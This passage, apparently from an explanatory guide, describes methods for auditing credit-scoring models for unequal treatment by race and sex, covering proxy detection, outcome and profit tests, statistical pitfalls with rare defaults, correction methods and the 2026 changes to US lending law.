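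If the model fails, the auditor sets one feature to the same value for every applicant, recalculates the decisions and repeats the test. The auditor does this for every value of every feature. If any value makes the model pass, Hurlin and colleagues call the feature a "candidate variable", meaning it may be responsible for the gap.

The German tree had six candidates: the length and purpose of the loan, credit history, savings, the status of the bank account, and whether the applicant had a telephone. The first five are clearly related to default, sex or both. Having a telephone is only weakly related to either, so an auditor looking for suspicious correlations would probably have missed it. Hurlin and colleagues suggest that features often reveal the group only in combination, so giving everyone the same value for one feature can break the pattern. When they recorded every applicant as having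 no telephone, the chance of a gap as large as the one observed arising by luck rose from 2% to 52%, while the AUC fell only from 0.839 to 0.833.

This method examines the credit model itself, unlike predicting sex from the features. A positive result shows that the gap depends on that feature in that model, but the feature could still be legitimate. In the returned payments example, recording everyone as having no returned payments gives them all a predicted risk of 4%, so the lender approves everybody and the gap closes. Similarly, in the German data, setting the bank account status to one particular value made the tree approve every applicant. The candidate list is best used for choosing which features to test further, by checking whether they predict default within each group.

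The failures may also be due to chance. Hurlin and colleagues trained and tested the German models on the same 1,000 loans, because splitting them would have left too few for some of the tests. They also tried 891 combinations of settings for the decision tree and reported 33 trees that failed on approval rates and had an AUC between 0.83 and 0.92. With a 5% threshold, a fair model fails one time in twenty, so an auditor who tries hundreds of settings should expect some failures.

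The Taiwanese data allowed a proper split, with 17,408 customers for training and 8,575 for testing. The candidate features in the XGBoost model that failed the test were credit history, bill amounts, previous payments and what the study calls the "funding amount", which is probably the credit limit. Setting everyone's previous payment to the same amount was enough for the model to pass, and lowered its AUC only from 0.770 to 0.767. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* found that credit limits and bill amounts revealed more about sex than the other financial features did, so two quite different methods pointed to some of the same features.

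### Auditing a model the lender keeps secret

All of these tests require access to the lender's features, and most also require access to its model. An outside auditor may have neither, and a lender may fear that an auditor who can request enough decisions could reconstruct the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a way to find where a gap arises while revealing less about the model.

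The auditor submits a pair of applicants, one from each group, and learns only the difference between their decisions. The answer is +1 if the lender would approve only the first applicant, −1 if it would approve only the second, and 0 if it would make the same decision on both. In the example with approval rates of 80% and 60%, random pairs give +1 in 32% of cases and −1 in 12%, so the average answer is 0.20, equal to the gap in approval rates. An answer of 0 doesn't reveal whether the lender would approve both applicants or refuse both.

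A bias probe is a function that describes these differences. The auditor can average the answers for pairs with particular values of a feature, such as two applicants who both earn £1,500 a month, to see where the gap is widest. To reduce the number of queries, Ajarra and Basu's algorithm keeps a set of probes that fit the answers so far and queries only pairs on which those probes disagree. Ajarra and Basu also prove that choosing a small set of such queries that would identify the lender's model is computationally hard in general, although this doesn't guarantee that any particular model stays secret.

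A dishonest lender could falsify its answers. To guard against this, a second version of the algorithm queries the lender on many similar pairs and takes the most common answer. This works only if false answers and real differences between similar pairs together affect fewer than half of the responses.

Ajarra and Basu warn that probes don't show how important a feature is to the model or what effect it has on decisions. Probes can't identify proxies either. In both the supermarket and the returned payments examples, the average answer is 0.6 in favour of group B, and the answer is always 0 when the two applicants have the same value of the feature. An auditor would learn that the gap depends on that feature, but would need repayment records and each borrower's group to find out why the feature predicts default.

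## Testing lending outcomes for unequal treatment

An auditor with repayment records and each borrower's group can test, without inspecting the model, whether the lender refuses or overcharges people in one group while giving better terms to equally risky people in another. Nobody can observe an applicant's true risk, so each test relies on something easier to measure. Each test can miss unequal treatment, and most can also indicate it where there is none.

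### Approval rates

The adverse impact ratio can be calculated from counts of each group's applications and approvals alone. US employment guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Hurlin and colleagues propose replacing such rules of thumb with formal statistical tests, but a significance test on approval rates still does not account for applicants' risk. In the returned payments example, the ratio is 0.25 even though the lender treats applicants with the same risk alike.

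The ratio also depends on who applies. Suppose the lender in the first worked example, whose ratio was 0.75, advertises and attracts 200 more applicants from group B, who are riskier than the earlier applicants, and approves 80 of them. Its approval rate in group B falls from 60% to 54%, and the ratio falls to 0.68, although 80 more people have loans and nobody has lost one. The ratio also leaves out price, so a lender could have a ratio of 1 while charging one group twice as much as the other.

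### Regression with controls

To take risk into account, auditors often compare applicants who look alike on paper. They fit a regression that predicts the lender's decision from measures of risk and the applicant's group:

log(odds of approval) = a + b₁ × credit score + b₂ × income + … + c × group

If c differs from zero, the lender seems to treat similar applicants differently. For interest rates, the auditor fits a linear version of the same equation.

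The measured gap between groups depends heavily on which controls the auditor has. *Empirical Fairness in Credit Scoring*, an online textbook chapter, illustrates this with simulated loans. One group pays 0.68 percentage points more than the other, and 0.30 of those points are added solely because of group membership. With controls for credit score, income, debt and loan size relative to the property's value, the regression estimate of this part is 0.29. Without credit scores, the estimate would be about 0.44, because the group that pays more has scores about 30 points lower and the lender charges more for lower scores. The chapter also contrasts two studies of real mortgages. Bartlett and colleagues (2022) found that minority borrowers paid 0.079 points more on purchase loans after controls for risk, while Bhutta and Hizmo (2021), who had more detail on each loan, found a gap close to zero.

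A transaction-based credit model can use thousands of features that an outsider never sees, so an outsider's regression is more likely to omit some that matter. An auditor who controls for every feature has a different problem. A blind model gives the same decision to any two applicants with the same features, so c is zero whatever the model has learned. Controlling for the supermarket in the earlier example would hide the proxy entirely. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that this kind of regression can detect only a direct effect of race or sex, which a blind model does not have.

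A regression can miss discrimination if it controls for the variable that lenders used to discriminate. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) calls this included-variable bias and gives the example of redlining, the historical practice of refusing mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. A regression that controlled for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, because the lenders discriminated by neighbourhood.

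Jung and colleagues propose controlling only for risk. The auditor first estimates each applicant's risk from everything known about them, including their group, and then compares decisions for people with the same estimated risk. If 100 people in each group have an estimated risk of 5%, and the lender approves 80 in group A and 60 in group B, the gap counts against the lender regardless of which features produced it. The auditor then calculates how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect the results to explain the gap. Jung and colleagues tried the method on 2.2 million police stops in New York and found larger racial gaps in searches than a regression with all the available controls did.

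In lending, selective labels limit this method because the risk estimates come only from approved applicants. The method also requires the groups to overlap in risk. In the supermarket example, everyone in group A has a risk of 10% and everyone in group B has a risk of 4%, so the auditor would have no matching applicants to compare.

### Default rates among approved borrowers

The economist Gary Becker proposed testing for discrimination by comparing loan outcomes between groups. If a lender sets a higher approval standard for group B than for group A, the people it approves in group B should default less often. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) traces this outcome test to the debate over lending. The test does not require a list of control variables.

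The outcome test's weakness is that it compares default rates, which describe the average borrower, while a double standard affects the marginal borrower, the riskiest one the lender will accept. Jung and colleagues give an example in which white applicants have a 95% or 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have a 99% or 50% chance. A lender that approves everyone with at least a 90% chance applies the same standard to both groups. But its white borrowers default 5% of the time and its Black borrowers 1%, so the outcome test wrongly indicates discrimination against Black applicants.

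The test can also miss a real double standard. Suppose a lender accepts risks up to 10% in group A but only up to 6% in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 100 people at 1% risk, 20 at 9% | 50 people at 1% risk, 50 at 5% |
| Refused | Nobody | 50 people at 8% risk |
| Expected defaults | 2.8 of 120 | 3 of 100 |
| Default rate | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The lender turns away 50 people in group B who are safer than 20 of its borrowers in group A. Group B's approved borrowers still default more often than group A's, so the outcome test would suggest that the lender favours group B.

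Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, combine two weak tests into a better one. The combined test finds discrimination against a group only if the lender approves that group less often and the group's approved borrowers repay more often. They prove that this finding is correct if the likelihood that an applicant belongs to the group steadily rises, or steadily falls, with the chance of repayment. In the table above, the approval and repayment comparisons point in opposite directions, so the combined test is inconclusive. It fails to detect the double standard, but it does not find discrimination against the wrong group.

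Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately at an online lender, for Black and white applicants and for Hispanic and white applicants. When they simulated many different cutoffs, the combined test was nearly always correct when it was conclusive. But it can fail if the lender can tell good borrowers from bad ones much more easily in one group than in the other. That could happen with bank data if one group's accounts contain much more information than the other's. The test also does not measure the size of the discrimination.

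### Calibration within each group

If a model overstates women's risk, a lender that prices by risk will overcharge them. A calibration test can detect this. It compares men and women with the same predicted risk, so a difference in the groups' overall risk does not bias it as it does the outcome test.

But predictions can be right on average and still too crude to separate good applicants from bad ones, as the thin-file example showed. A lender with detailed records on group A and poor records on group B could pass a calibration test while refusing most of the applicants in group B who would have repaid.

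*Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (Boddupalli, 2026) examines 1.34 million LendingClub loans made between 2007 and 2018. The model's calibration curves were nearly identical for three income groups, but it caught 73% of the defaulters who earned under $50,000 and only 56% of those who earned over $100,000. Removing income from the model cut this gap from 16.9 percentage points to 7.5. Also removing the interest rate, which reflects the lender's earlier assessment of the borrower, cut it to 3.6. Boddupalli attributes the remaining gap mainly to loan size and home ownership, which carry information about income.

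The original gap does not necessarily mean that the model misjudges anyone, although Boddupalli treats it as a disparity that calibration hides. The calibrated model in the first worked example also caught a larger share of defaulters in the riskier group (80% versus 60%).

### Comparing profits

If a lender sets interest rates by risk, an auditor can compare how much each group's loans earned. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of £1,000, wants to earn about 9.3% on each group, and gets nothing back from defaulters:

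| | Predicted default risk | Interest rate | True default risk | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2% | 11.5% | 2% | 9.3% |
| Group B | 8% | 18.8% | 8% | 9.3% |
| Group C | 5% | 15.0% | 3% | 11.6% |

Group B defaults four times as often as group A, but the lender earns the same return on both because its prices match their risks. It earns more from group C because it overestimates that group's risk and overcharges its members. This profit test avoids the problem that average borrowers can differ from marginal ones, as long as the lender aims for the same return on every loan.

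Whether a test finds bias can depend on how the auditor measures profit. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues studied a high-cost British lender that assigned applicants to loan examiners almost at random. Some examiners approved people whom others would have refused, so the researchers could use the differences between examiners to estimate the profit on borderline applicants. They found significant bias against immigrant and older applicants when they used the firm's preferred measure of long-run profit, but none when they used the short-run measure by which the firm judged its examiners. An automated lender has no examiners to compare, but it could get similar evidence by approving a few randomly chosen applicants who narrowly miss its cutoff.

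### An audit of a US fintech lender

Coots and colleagues ran the profit test on 79,251 unsecured personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. The platform approved and priced every loan automatically. Its model used both traditional and non-traditional data. Unlike most outside auditors, the researchers had all of the model's inputs. They also had a separate set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023.

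The audit relied on inferred race and sex, with the probabilities as weights. Coots and colleagues added up each group's monthly payments and calculated the internal rate of return, which is the yearly interest rate at which the value of the repayments equals the money lent. The results were:

| Borrowers | Share who defaulted | Average interest rate (APR) | Lender's yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
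| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |

The lender earned less on loans to Black borrowers and to men, which suggests that it charged them too little for their risk. Men and women paid almost the same interest, although men defaulted more often. Black borrowers paid slightly less than Hispanic borrowers but defaulted more. The gaps in earnings are modest, with a difference between men and women of about $8 a year for each $1,000 still owed.

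The pattern was similar when Coots and colleagues averaged the returns on individual loans and when they assigned each borrower the single most likely race and sex. Within each racial group, loans to men also earned less than loans to women.

#### Could something else explain the gaps?

Differences in the lender's target returns do not explain why loans to Black borrowers and men earned less. The lender's pricing rule aimed for a higher return on riskier loans. Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, and the lender's target returns for them were among the highest, so their loans should have earned slightly more.

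Another possibility is that men and Black borrowers shop around more and accept only good offers. To test this, Coots and colleagues estimated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested. They fitted a linear model of returns on the risk score, loan amount and interest rate, then applied it to the later applications. Estimated returns fell overall, but the gaps between groups stayed much the same.

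This check involves some guesswork, since only 14.7% of approved applicants accepted an offer, and they may differ from those who didn't. The acceptance rates give mixed support to the shopping explanation. Men accepted offers slightly less often than women (13.8% against 15.4%), but Black applicants accepted them more often than white applicants (16.4% against 13.4%).

A lender might also charge some people more because it expects them to accept a high price, which would produce the same gaps in profit. Coots and colleagues think the test should catch this practice because it has nothing to do with the borrower's risk.

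#### Errors in the predicted risks

The lender withheld its internal risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a blind XGBoost model on the same features. It predicted risk accurately for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but clearly understated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overstated that of women. To check the lender's actual model, they compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate, since the rate should rise with the lender's risk score. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

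In the earlier linear formula, c is above zero if Black borrowers default more often than other people with the same features. In that case, a blind model understates their risk. Coots and colleagues suggest that the features may leave out things that affect repayment, such as help from family and friends in a bad month, but they could not identify the cause.

They also trained an aware model, which included the race and sex probabilities, and its predictions matched the observed default rates in every group. They then simulated how switching to it would change the lender's decisions:

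| Applicants | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | about −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | about +1 point | almost none |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | almost none |

The aware model is fairer in that people with the same risk would pay similar prices, but it would give fewer loans to Black applicants. Coots and colleagues simulate it only as an illustration because they consider such a model illegal under current US law. The blind model had an AUC of 0.665 and the aware model 0.667, a difference within the margin of error, so a lender that checked only how well its model ranked borrowers would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

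#### How far the results reach

The audit covers only the pricing of loans that the lender made. If the lender had refused half of all Black applicants at random and priced the other loans correctly, returns would have been equal across groups and the profit test would not have detected the discrimination. The test therefore can't replace a check of approvals.

Coots and colleagues note that errors in the inferred demographics may make the gaps look smaller than they are, but in the North Carolina voter data such errors also exaggerated one gap. The inferences depend partly on where people live, so adding race probabilities to the aware model may also have added information about neighbourhoods. The loans ran for three years from 2019, so the repayments cover the pandemic, when job losses and government support may have affected groups differently.

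One lender cannot represent a whole market, but some other evidence supports the same conclusion. Coots and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which credit scores understated risk for Black borrowers. Gies College of Business (2025) describes research by Liu and Liang that found a systematic bias against women in credit scores used in subprime lending, which serves people with poor credit records.

### Why rare defaults mislead these tests

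About 11% of the loans in the fintech audit defaulted. Many lenders have far fewer defaults, and some groups have few borrowers, so their audits rest on much less evidence.

Suppose a model predicts a 4% default rate for a group of 200 borrowers, or 8 defaults, but 12 occur. The observed rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.5% to 10.2%, so the true risk could match the model's prediction or be more than double it. With 20,000 borrowers and 1,200 defaults, the interval would be 5.7% to 6.3%, and the auditor could be confident that the model understated the risk. If the group's true rate is 6%, a test on 200 loans has only about a one in three chance of detecting the error, and an 80% chance would require about 850 loans.

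Measures that depend on defaulters alone are even less certain. If the group has 8 defaulters and the model catches 4, the catch rate is 50%, with a confidence interval from about 22% to 78%. Each additional defaulter caught raises the rate by 12.5 points. The share of good applicants approved is much more certain because it is calculated from the other 192 people. If the lender approves 90% of them, the margin of error is about plus or minus 4 points.

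#### Perfect fairness by accident

*Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024) examines six common fairness measures on every possible set of results for 56 people, about 553 million in all. When one outcome was rare, some measures could take only a few values and were often exactly zero, which looks like perfect fairness.

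If each group has only one defaulter, for instance, the model catches either 0% or 100% of each group's defaulters, so the gap between the two rates can only be −100, 0 or +100 percentage points. If the four combinations are equally likely, the gap is zero half the time. If either group has no defaulters, the gap is undefined.

The equal opportunity difference is less reliable when the auditor treats default, rather than repayment, as the positive outcome, because it is then calculated from only a few people. The examples here use repayment, the larger class. In tests on US income data, Brzezinski and colleagues found that equal opportunity became unstable when the positive class was very rare, while the gap in approval rates was among the steadiest measures. Their exact probabilities do not carry over to credit because their counts treat every possible result as equally likely, which would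 not be true of any real model.

#### Cutoffs that hide a gap

Even with plenty of data, a measure that uses a cutoff can make a gap look small. In *Algorithmic Fairness on Imbalanced Datasets*, a 2025 conference presentation listed in the University of Edinburgh Business School's *Past papers*, Chen and Calabrese tested common machine learning methods on several public credit datasets with varying class imbalance. When defaults were very rare, measures based on one cutoff often understated the differences between groups, while measures that used the whole range of predictions were more stable. They also propose a weighting that gives more emphasis to gaps when the outcome is rare.

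The earlier example with two bell curves shows why. With a 10% cutoff, the groups' approval rates were 7 points apart. If everyone's odds of default were ten times lower, the same cutoff would approve over 99.9% of both groups, and the gap would be 0.02 points. But the model would still rank people in the same order, so in both cases a random person from the riskier group has a 64% chance of getting a higher predicted risk than a random person from the safer one.

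The small gap can be misleading, depending on how the lender uses the scores. If it approves nearly everyone, few people in either group lose out. But if it also sets interest rates or credit limits by predicted risk, or later lowers its cutoff, the cutoff will have hidden a difference between the groups that affects people. An auditor who tests at a 50% cutoff when the lender uses 5% will almost certainly understate the gap.

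One measure that needs no cutoff is the difference between groups in average score among people with the same outcome, which *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls imbalance. In the first worked example, repayers had an average predicted risk of 15% in group A and 21% in group B, an imbalance of 6 percentage points. But this difference also shrinks as default gets rarer, because all the predicted risks get closer to zero, so the gap still has to be judged relative to those risks.

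#### Gaps that appear after normalisation

When rates are small, an auditor can make the gap between two groups' rates comparable by dividing it by the larger rate. Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* for models that detect fraudulent card payments. Like credit models built on bank transactions, these models use transaction data to predict something rare, though they do not decide who gets credit.

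Kamalaruban and colleagues used two synthetic datasets of card transactions and trained models on each, with and without the cardholder's gender. They set the cutoff so that the model raised five false alarms for every fraud it caught, then compared men and women. For the false alarm rate, the share of genuine payments that the model flags, the normalised gap is

|rate for men − rate for women| / larger of the two rates

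If a model wrongly flags 0.2% of men's genuine payments and 0.3% of women's, the raw gap is only 0.1 percentage points. The normalised gap is 0.33, because the men's rate is a third lower than the women's.

A gap between men and women counted as significant if it was above 0.05. Before normalisation, the gaps in false alarms and in precision (the share of flagged payments that were fraudulent) were below 0.05. After normalisation, they were above it in both datasets. The gap in the share of fraud caught stayed small when a single cutoff was used to flag payments, but in one dataset it became significant when each gender had its own cutoff, chosen to give the same ratio of false alarms to caught frauds. There was almost no gap in AUC, because it was above 0.9 for both men and women.

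Removing gender did not reduce the gaps, which Kamalaruban and colleagues take as a sign of proxies. They may be right, but gaps can also persist when the underlying rates differ. In one dataset, men's and women's fraud rates differed by about 10% of the larger rate. The audit also used synthetic data, which limits what it shows about real customers.

Normalisation can exaggerate gaps as well as reveal them. If a model wrongly flags 30 of 10,000 genuine payments by men and 28 of 10,000 by women, the normalised gap is 0.07, above the 0.05 threshold, although chance could easily produce a difference of two. An auditor should therefore report the raw gap, the normalised gap and a confidence interval.

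When a lender refuses few people, the adverse impact ratio can look excellent even if one group's refusal rate is much higher than another's. For example, if the lender approves 98% of group A and 96% of group B, the ratio is 0.98, but group B's refusal rate is twice group A's.

### What to track over time

A lender that passes every test at launch can fail later as its applicants, the economy or its own model changes. Hurlin and colleagues see fairness tests as part of backtesting, the regular checks lenders already run on calibration, stability over time and whether borrowers in the same risk grade have similar risk. *Empirical Fairness in Credit Scoring* similarly recommends a set of measures for each group and a check for drift between monthly cohorts of applicants.

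Some measures are available immediately, while others take years:

| Track for each group | When the lender knows it | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, accounts the lender cannot score, and refusals | At once | Different people are applying, or the model has become stricter |
| Values of the main features, such as returned payments | At once | Customers or banks have changed their behaviour |
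| Interest rates at each level of predicted risk | At once | The pricing rules favour one group |
| Early missed payments | Within a few months | The model may be misjudging the group's risk |
| Defaults compared with the number predicted | After about 12 months | The model is misjudging the group's risk |
| Return on the loans | When the loans end | Prices have not matched the risk |

The lender should keep each month's loans separate and record the model version and cutoff it used. Otherwise it can't tell whether a new gap comes from the economy or from its own changes. It should also log payment holidays and any change in what counts as a default, since both can distort a group's recorded default rate. After retraining the model, it should rerun all the tests, even if the AUC is the same, because Hurlin and colleagues found that fairness depended strongly on a model's training settings.

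A lender that checks five measures for six groups every month makes 360 comparisons a year, and at the 5% threshold about 18 would look significant even if nothing were wrong. A gap that persists for several months is better evidence than a gap in a single month, and the lender should decide in advance how large a gap will trigger an investigation.

Someone outside the lender's business also needs to look at the results. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) studied lenders' fairness programmes in practice and found that their success depends on how well they deal with competing business incentives and unclear rules. They also found that supervision by regulators has played a unique role in making these programmes work.

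Small groups are the hardest to monitor. A group that takes out 200 loans a year needs more than four years to reach the 850 loans in the calculation above, and by then the model and the economy will probably have changed. The lender can combine several months of data for such a group, but it will then notice problems later. In the meantime, it has to rely more on refusals and prices, which it knows for every applicant without waiting for defaults.

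## Correcting a model, and what the law allows

A lender whose audit finds a proxy or an unexplained gap has to decide how to change its model and whether the change is lawful. Most remedies require knowing which group people belong to. The law treats using this information to build a model differently from using it to decide on a particular applicant.

### What each remedy changes

In the earlier examples, a blind model adds 3.6 percentage points to a supermarket shopper's predicted risk, all of it borrowed from group membership. It adds 6 points for a returned direct debit, none of it borrowed. An ideal remedy would cut the supermarket's weight to 0 and leave the returned payment's at 6:

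| Remedy | Supermarket's weight | Returned payment's weight | Whose group must the lender know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (blind model) | 3.6 | 6 | Nobody's |
| Drop the feature | 0 | 0 | Past borrowers', to choose the feature |
| Reweight the training records | 0 | 4.1 | Past borrowers' |
| Adversarial training, full strength | 0 | 0 | Past borrowers' |
| Train with the group, score everyone alike | 0 | 6 | Past borrowers' |
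| Aware model | 0 | 6 | Past borrowers' and applicants' |
| Separate cutoffs | 3.6 | 6 | Past borrowers' and applicants' |

Dropping a feature discards any legitimate information it carries about repayment. Adjusting the feature is often better, for example by counting benefits as income without a separate flag for child benefit.

**Reweighting** makes some past loans count for more in training, so that every group appears to have the same default rate. Each loan gets the weight

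(group's share of loans × outcome's share of loans) / share of loans with both

In the first worked example, 20% of group A and 30% of group B default. Reweighting counts each default as 1.25 loans in group A and 0.83 in group B, so both groups appear to default at 25%. Inferring the group then no longer helps the model, so the supermarket stops affecting its predictions. But reweighting also understates real differences in risk. When the model uses returned payments, it predicts a default rate of 9.0% for people who have had one and 5.0% for everyone else, when the true rates are 10% and 4%.

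**Adversarial training** trains a second model to predict each borrower's group from the first model's output or internal calculations, and penalises the first model when those predictions are correct. At full strength, the first model's output contains no information about the group, so a model whose only feature is returned payments can't use them at all. Lenders normally choose a milder penalty.

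**Training with the group and scoring everyone alike** is Lam's proposed causal method for debiasing alternative data. The lender includes race or sex when it trains the model, so that each feature keeps only the weight it has within a group. It then scores every applicant with the same value, such as white or male. In the supermarket example, scoring everyone as group B predicts 4% for all and scoring everyone as group A predicts 10%, while the true average is 7%. Averaging the two predictions in proportion to the groups' sizes corrects the total. Lam tried the method on a public survey of American mortgages and reports better accuracy across racial groups. Lam would apply it to data such as education and zip codes but not to bank cash flow, though some cash-flow data probably needs it too.

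**Separate cutoffs** for each group change the lending decisions but not the model. In the earlier example with two bell curves, a lender with a 10% cutoff approved 95.6% of the safer group and 88.5% of the riskier one. To approve 95.6% of both, it would have to accept risks of up to 15.4% in the riskier group. If it earns £100 on a repaid loan and loses £900 on a default, the riskiest of those loans would lose it about £55 each on average. It would also refuse someone in the safer group with a 12% risk while approving someone in the riskier group with a 15% risk.

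### What the remedies achieved on real data

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) tests several of these remedies on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a 12-month default rate of 15.2%. The data include credit scores, income, past arrears, app logins and psychometric tests, but few features from bank transactions. The lender had no record of ethnicity, so the study inferred membership of a disadvantaged group from surnames and postcodes.

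| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression, reweighted | 0.723 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Gradient boosting, adversarial training | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Reweighting raised the ratio above four fifths but lowered AUC by 1.1 points. It also roughly halved the equal opportunity difference, which had been 16.5 percentage points. The adversarially trained model was both more accurate and fairer than the plain logistic regression. A third remedy reversed some of the neural network's borderline decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group, which raised the network's ratio to 0.81.

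However, some of the published figures contradict each other. An approval gap of 5.7 points and a ratio of 0.67 imply that the logistic regression approved only about 12% of the disadvantaged group and 17% of everyone else. Since about 85% of applicants would repay, a model that refused so many could be correct for at most about a third of applicants, yet the study reports 78.5% accuracy. It also calls the model well calibrated based on a Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted risks) of 0.162, although predicting 15.2% for everybody would give a better score of 0.129. The study also reports a weight for the group indicator in a model that supposedly did not use it. The direction of the results is plausible because it agrees with Kozodoi and colleagues' tests of fairness corrections, but the exact loss of 1.1 points needs confirming elsewhere.

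An earlier paper by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), tested separate cutoffs. It used credit bureau files from 2000 to 2021 to predict who would fall 90 days behind within two years, and compared people in lower-income neighbourhoods (those with a median income below 80% of the surrounding area's) with everyone else. With a single cutoff, a creditworthy person in a lower-income neighbourhood was about 6 percentage points less likely to be classed as a good risk than one elsewhere, partly because credit scores predict less well in lower-income neighbourhoods.

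A lower score cutoff for those neighbourhoods closed much of this gap, but the lender would also approve more people who later defaulted. The trade-off improved when the economists combined the separate cutoffs with a more sophisticated model. The method works with any score, even if the lender does not know how it is calculated. Meursault and colleagues left open whether the method was legal, because American lenders generally avoid using an applicant's location as a stand-in for race.

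### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A lender can train many models with different features, settings and training weights rather than choose one remedy in advance. It then compares their accuracy and group gaps on loans kept out of training, looking for a less discriminatory alternative, which is a model that predicts about as well with smaller gaps. Such a model may lose little accuracy. In Hurlin and colleagues' German decision tree, for example, the gap between men and women depended on a telephone flag that added little to the model's accuracy. Sometimes the lender may find little improvement, as the Federal Reserve economists did when they removed credit bureau features one at a time.

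A search can also produce an improvement that exists only in the test data. Suppose 100 candidate models all have a true adverse impact ratio of 0.75, and the lender tests each on 1,000 applicants from each group. Chance typically moves a measured ratio by about 0.02. If the errors were unrelated, the highest measured ratio would be about 0.81, enough to pass the four-fifths rule. Models tested on the same applicants share some of their errors, which reduces the effect, but the lender should still confirm its choice on applicants it did not use in the search.

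The lender also has to decide how much accuracy it will give up. Expected profit at the cutoff the lender will use is a more informative measure of this loss than AUC, because AUC also falls when the model gets worse at ranking applicants the lender would refuse anyway, which doesn't reduce profit.

### Should lenders use group information to correct predictions?

Blindness does not prevent proxies, so some people conclude that a lender should tell the model who belongs to which group. Their argument has four premises:

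1. A blind model misjudges the risk of some groups.
2. Group information would correct the error.
3. Correcting the error makes lending fairer.
4. No less intrusive remedy would do as well.

The fintech audit found misjudgement by race and sex, while the Federal Reserve economists found almost none in credit bureau data. Because the evidence differs between lenders, a lender has to test its own model before it can say that the model needs correcting.

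Group information fully corrects the error only if it is accurate. If the labels were inferred from names and addresses, the proxy features would keep some of the weight that belongs to group membership, and the model could use the neighbourhood information in the labels for other purposes.

The most contested step is whether a more accurate prediction is a fairer one. Supporters can point to the supermarket shoppers in group B, whose predictions an aware model corrects. But with a 6% cutoff, the model also refuses everyone in group A purely because of their group, although 90% of them would repay. The simulated aware model in the fintech audit likewise approved fewer Black applicants. Someone who supports using group information to get disadvantaged groups more credit may have to oppose it in cases like the one in the audit.

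The claim that nothing less intrusive would work is the weakest. Lam's method uses the group only in training, so two applicants with identical records get identical predictions. It removes the borrowed weight but leaves some error. In the supermarket example, everyone gets 7%, although the groups' true risks are 10% and 4%. Better direct evidence of ability to repay, which Prince and Schwarcz suggest, could reduce that error without using anyone's group.

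The argument is therefore much stronger for using group information to test and train models than for using it to score applicants.

### Why the law permits some remedies and forbids others

The main American statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which the CFPB implements through Regulation B. It bars lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. A flag for benefit payments can therefore itself use a protected characteristic.

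A lender commits disparate treatment if a protected characteristic is a reason for its decision, and a good motive is generally not a defence. This rules out most models that use a protected characteristic as an input, as well as separate cutoffs by race or sex. Age is a partial exception, because ECOA lets lenders use it in a statistically sound scoring system, provided that the system doesn't count old age against the applicant.

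Until July 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B set out a three-step test for disparate impact, with these questions:

1. Does the practice have a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group?
2. Does it meet a legitimate business need?
3. Could the lender meet that need as well by means with a less unequal effect?

The last question is why lenders look for less discriminatory alternatives. In the supermarket example, the lender would struggle to justify a feature that has no predictive value within either group. Returned payments would be easier to justify, even though the approval rates are the same.

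Dropping a feature or replacing the model for everyone does not use an applicant's group, so it usually avoids disparate treatment. Remedies that use the group only in training are less certain to avoid it. Lam argues that scoring every applicant as white satisfies the ban on disparate treatment because it treats everyone the same. A court could instead focus on why the lender adopted the correction.

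### The American changes of 2026

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB published its new rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. The amended regulation provides that ECOA does not recognise the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact. A neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic.

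The word "advantaging" matters when a lender chooses a remedy. A lender that reweights its data to raise one group's approvals could be accused of designing the model to favour that group. Removing a feature because it has no predictive value within groups is easier to defend.

The rule also restricted special purpose credit programs, which let a lender offer credit to a class of people who would otherwise not get it. For-profit lenders may no longer define such a class by race, colour, national origin or sex, which closes most of this lawful route to separate cutoffs. On 25 August, seven federal agencies withdrew a 2022 statement supporting these programs, according to Orrick's *Agencies jointly rescind 2022 interagency statement on special purpose credit programs* (2026).

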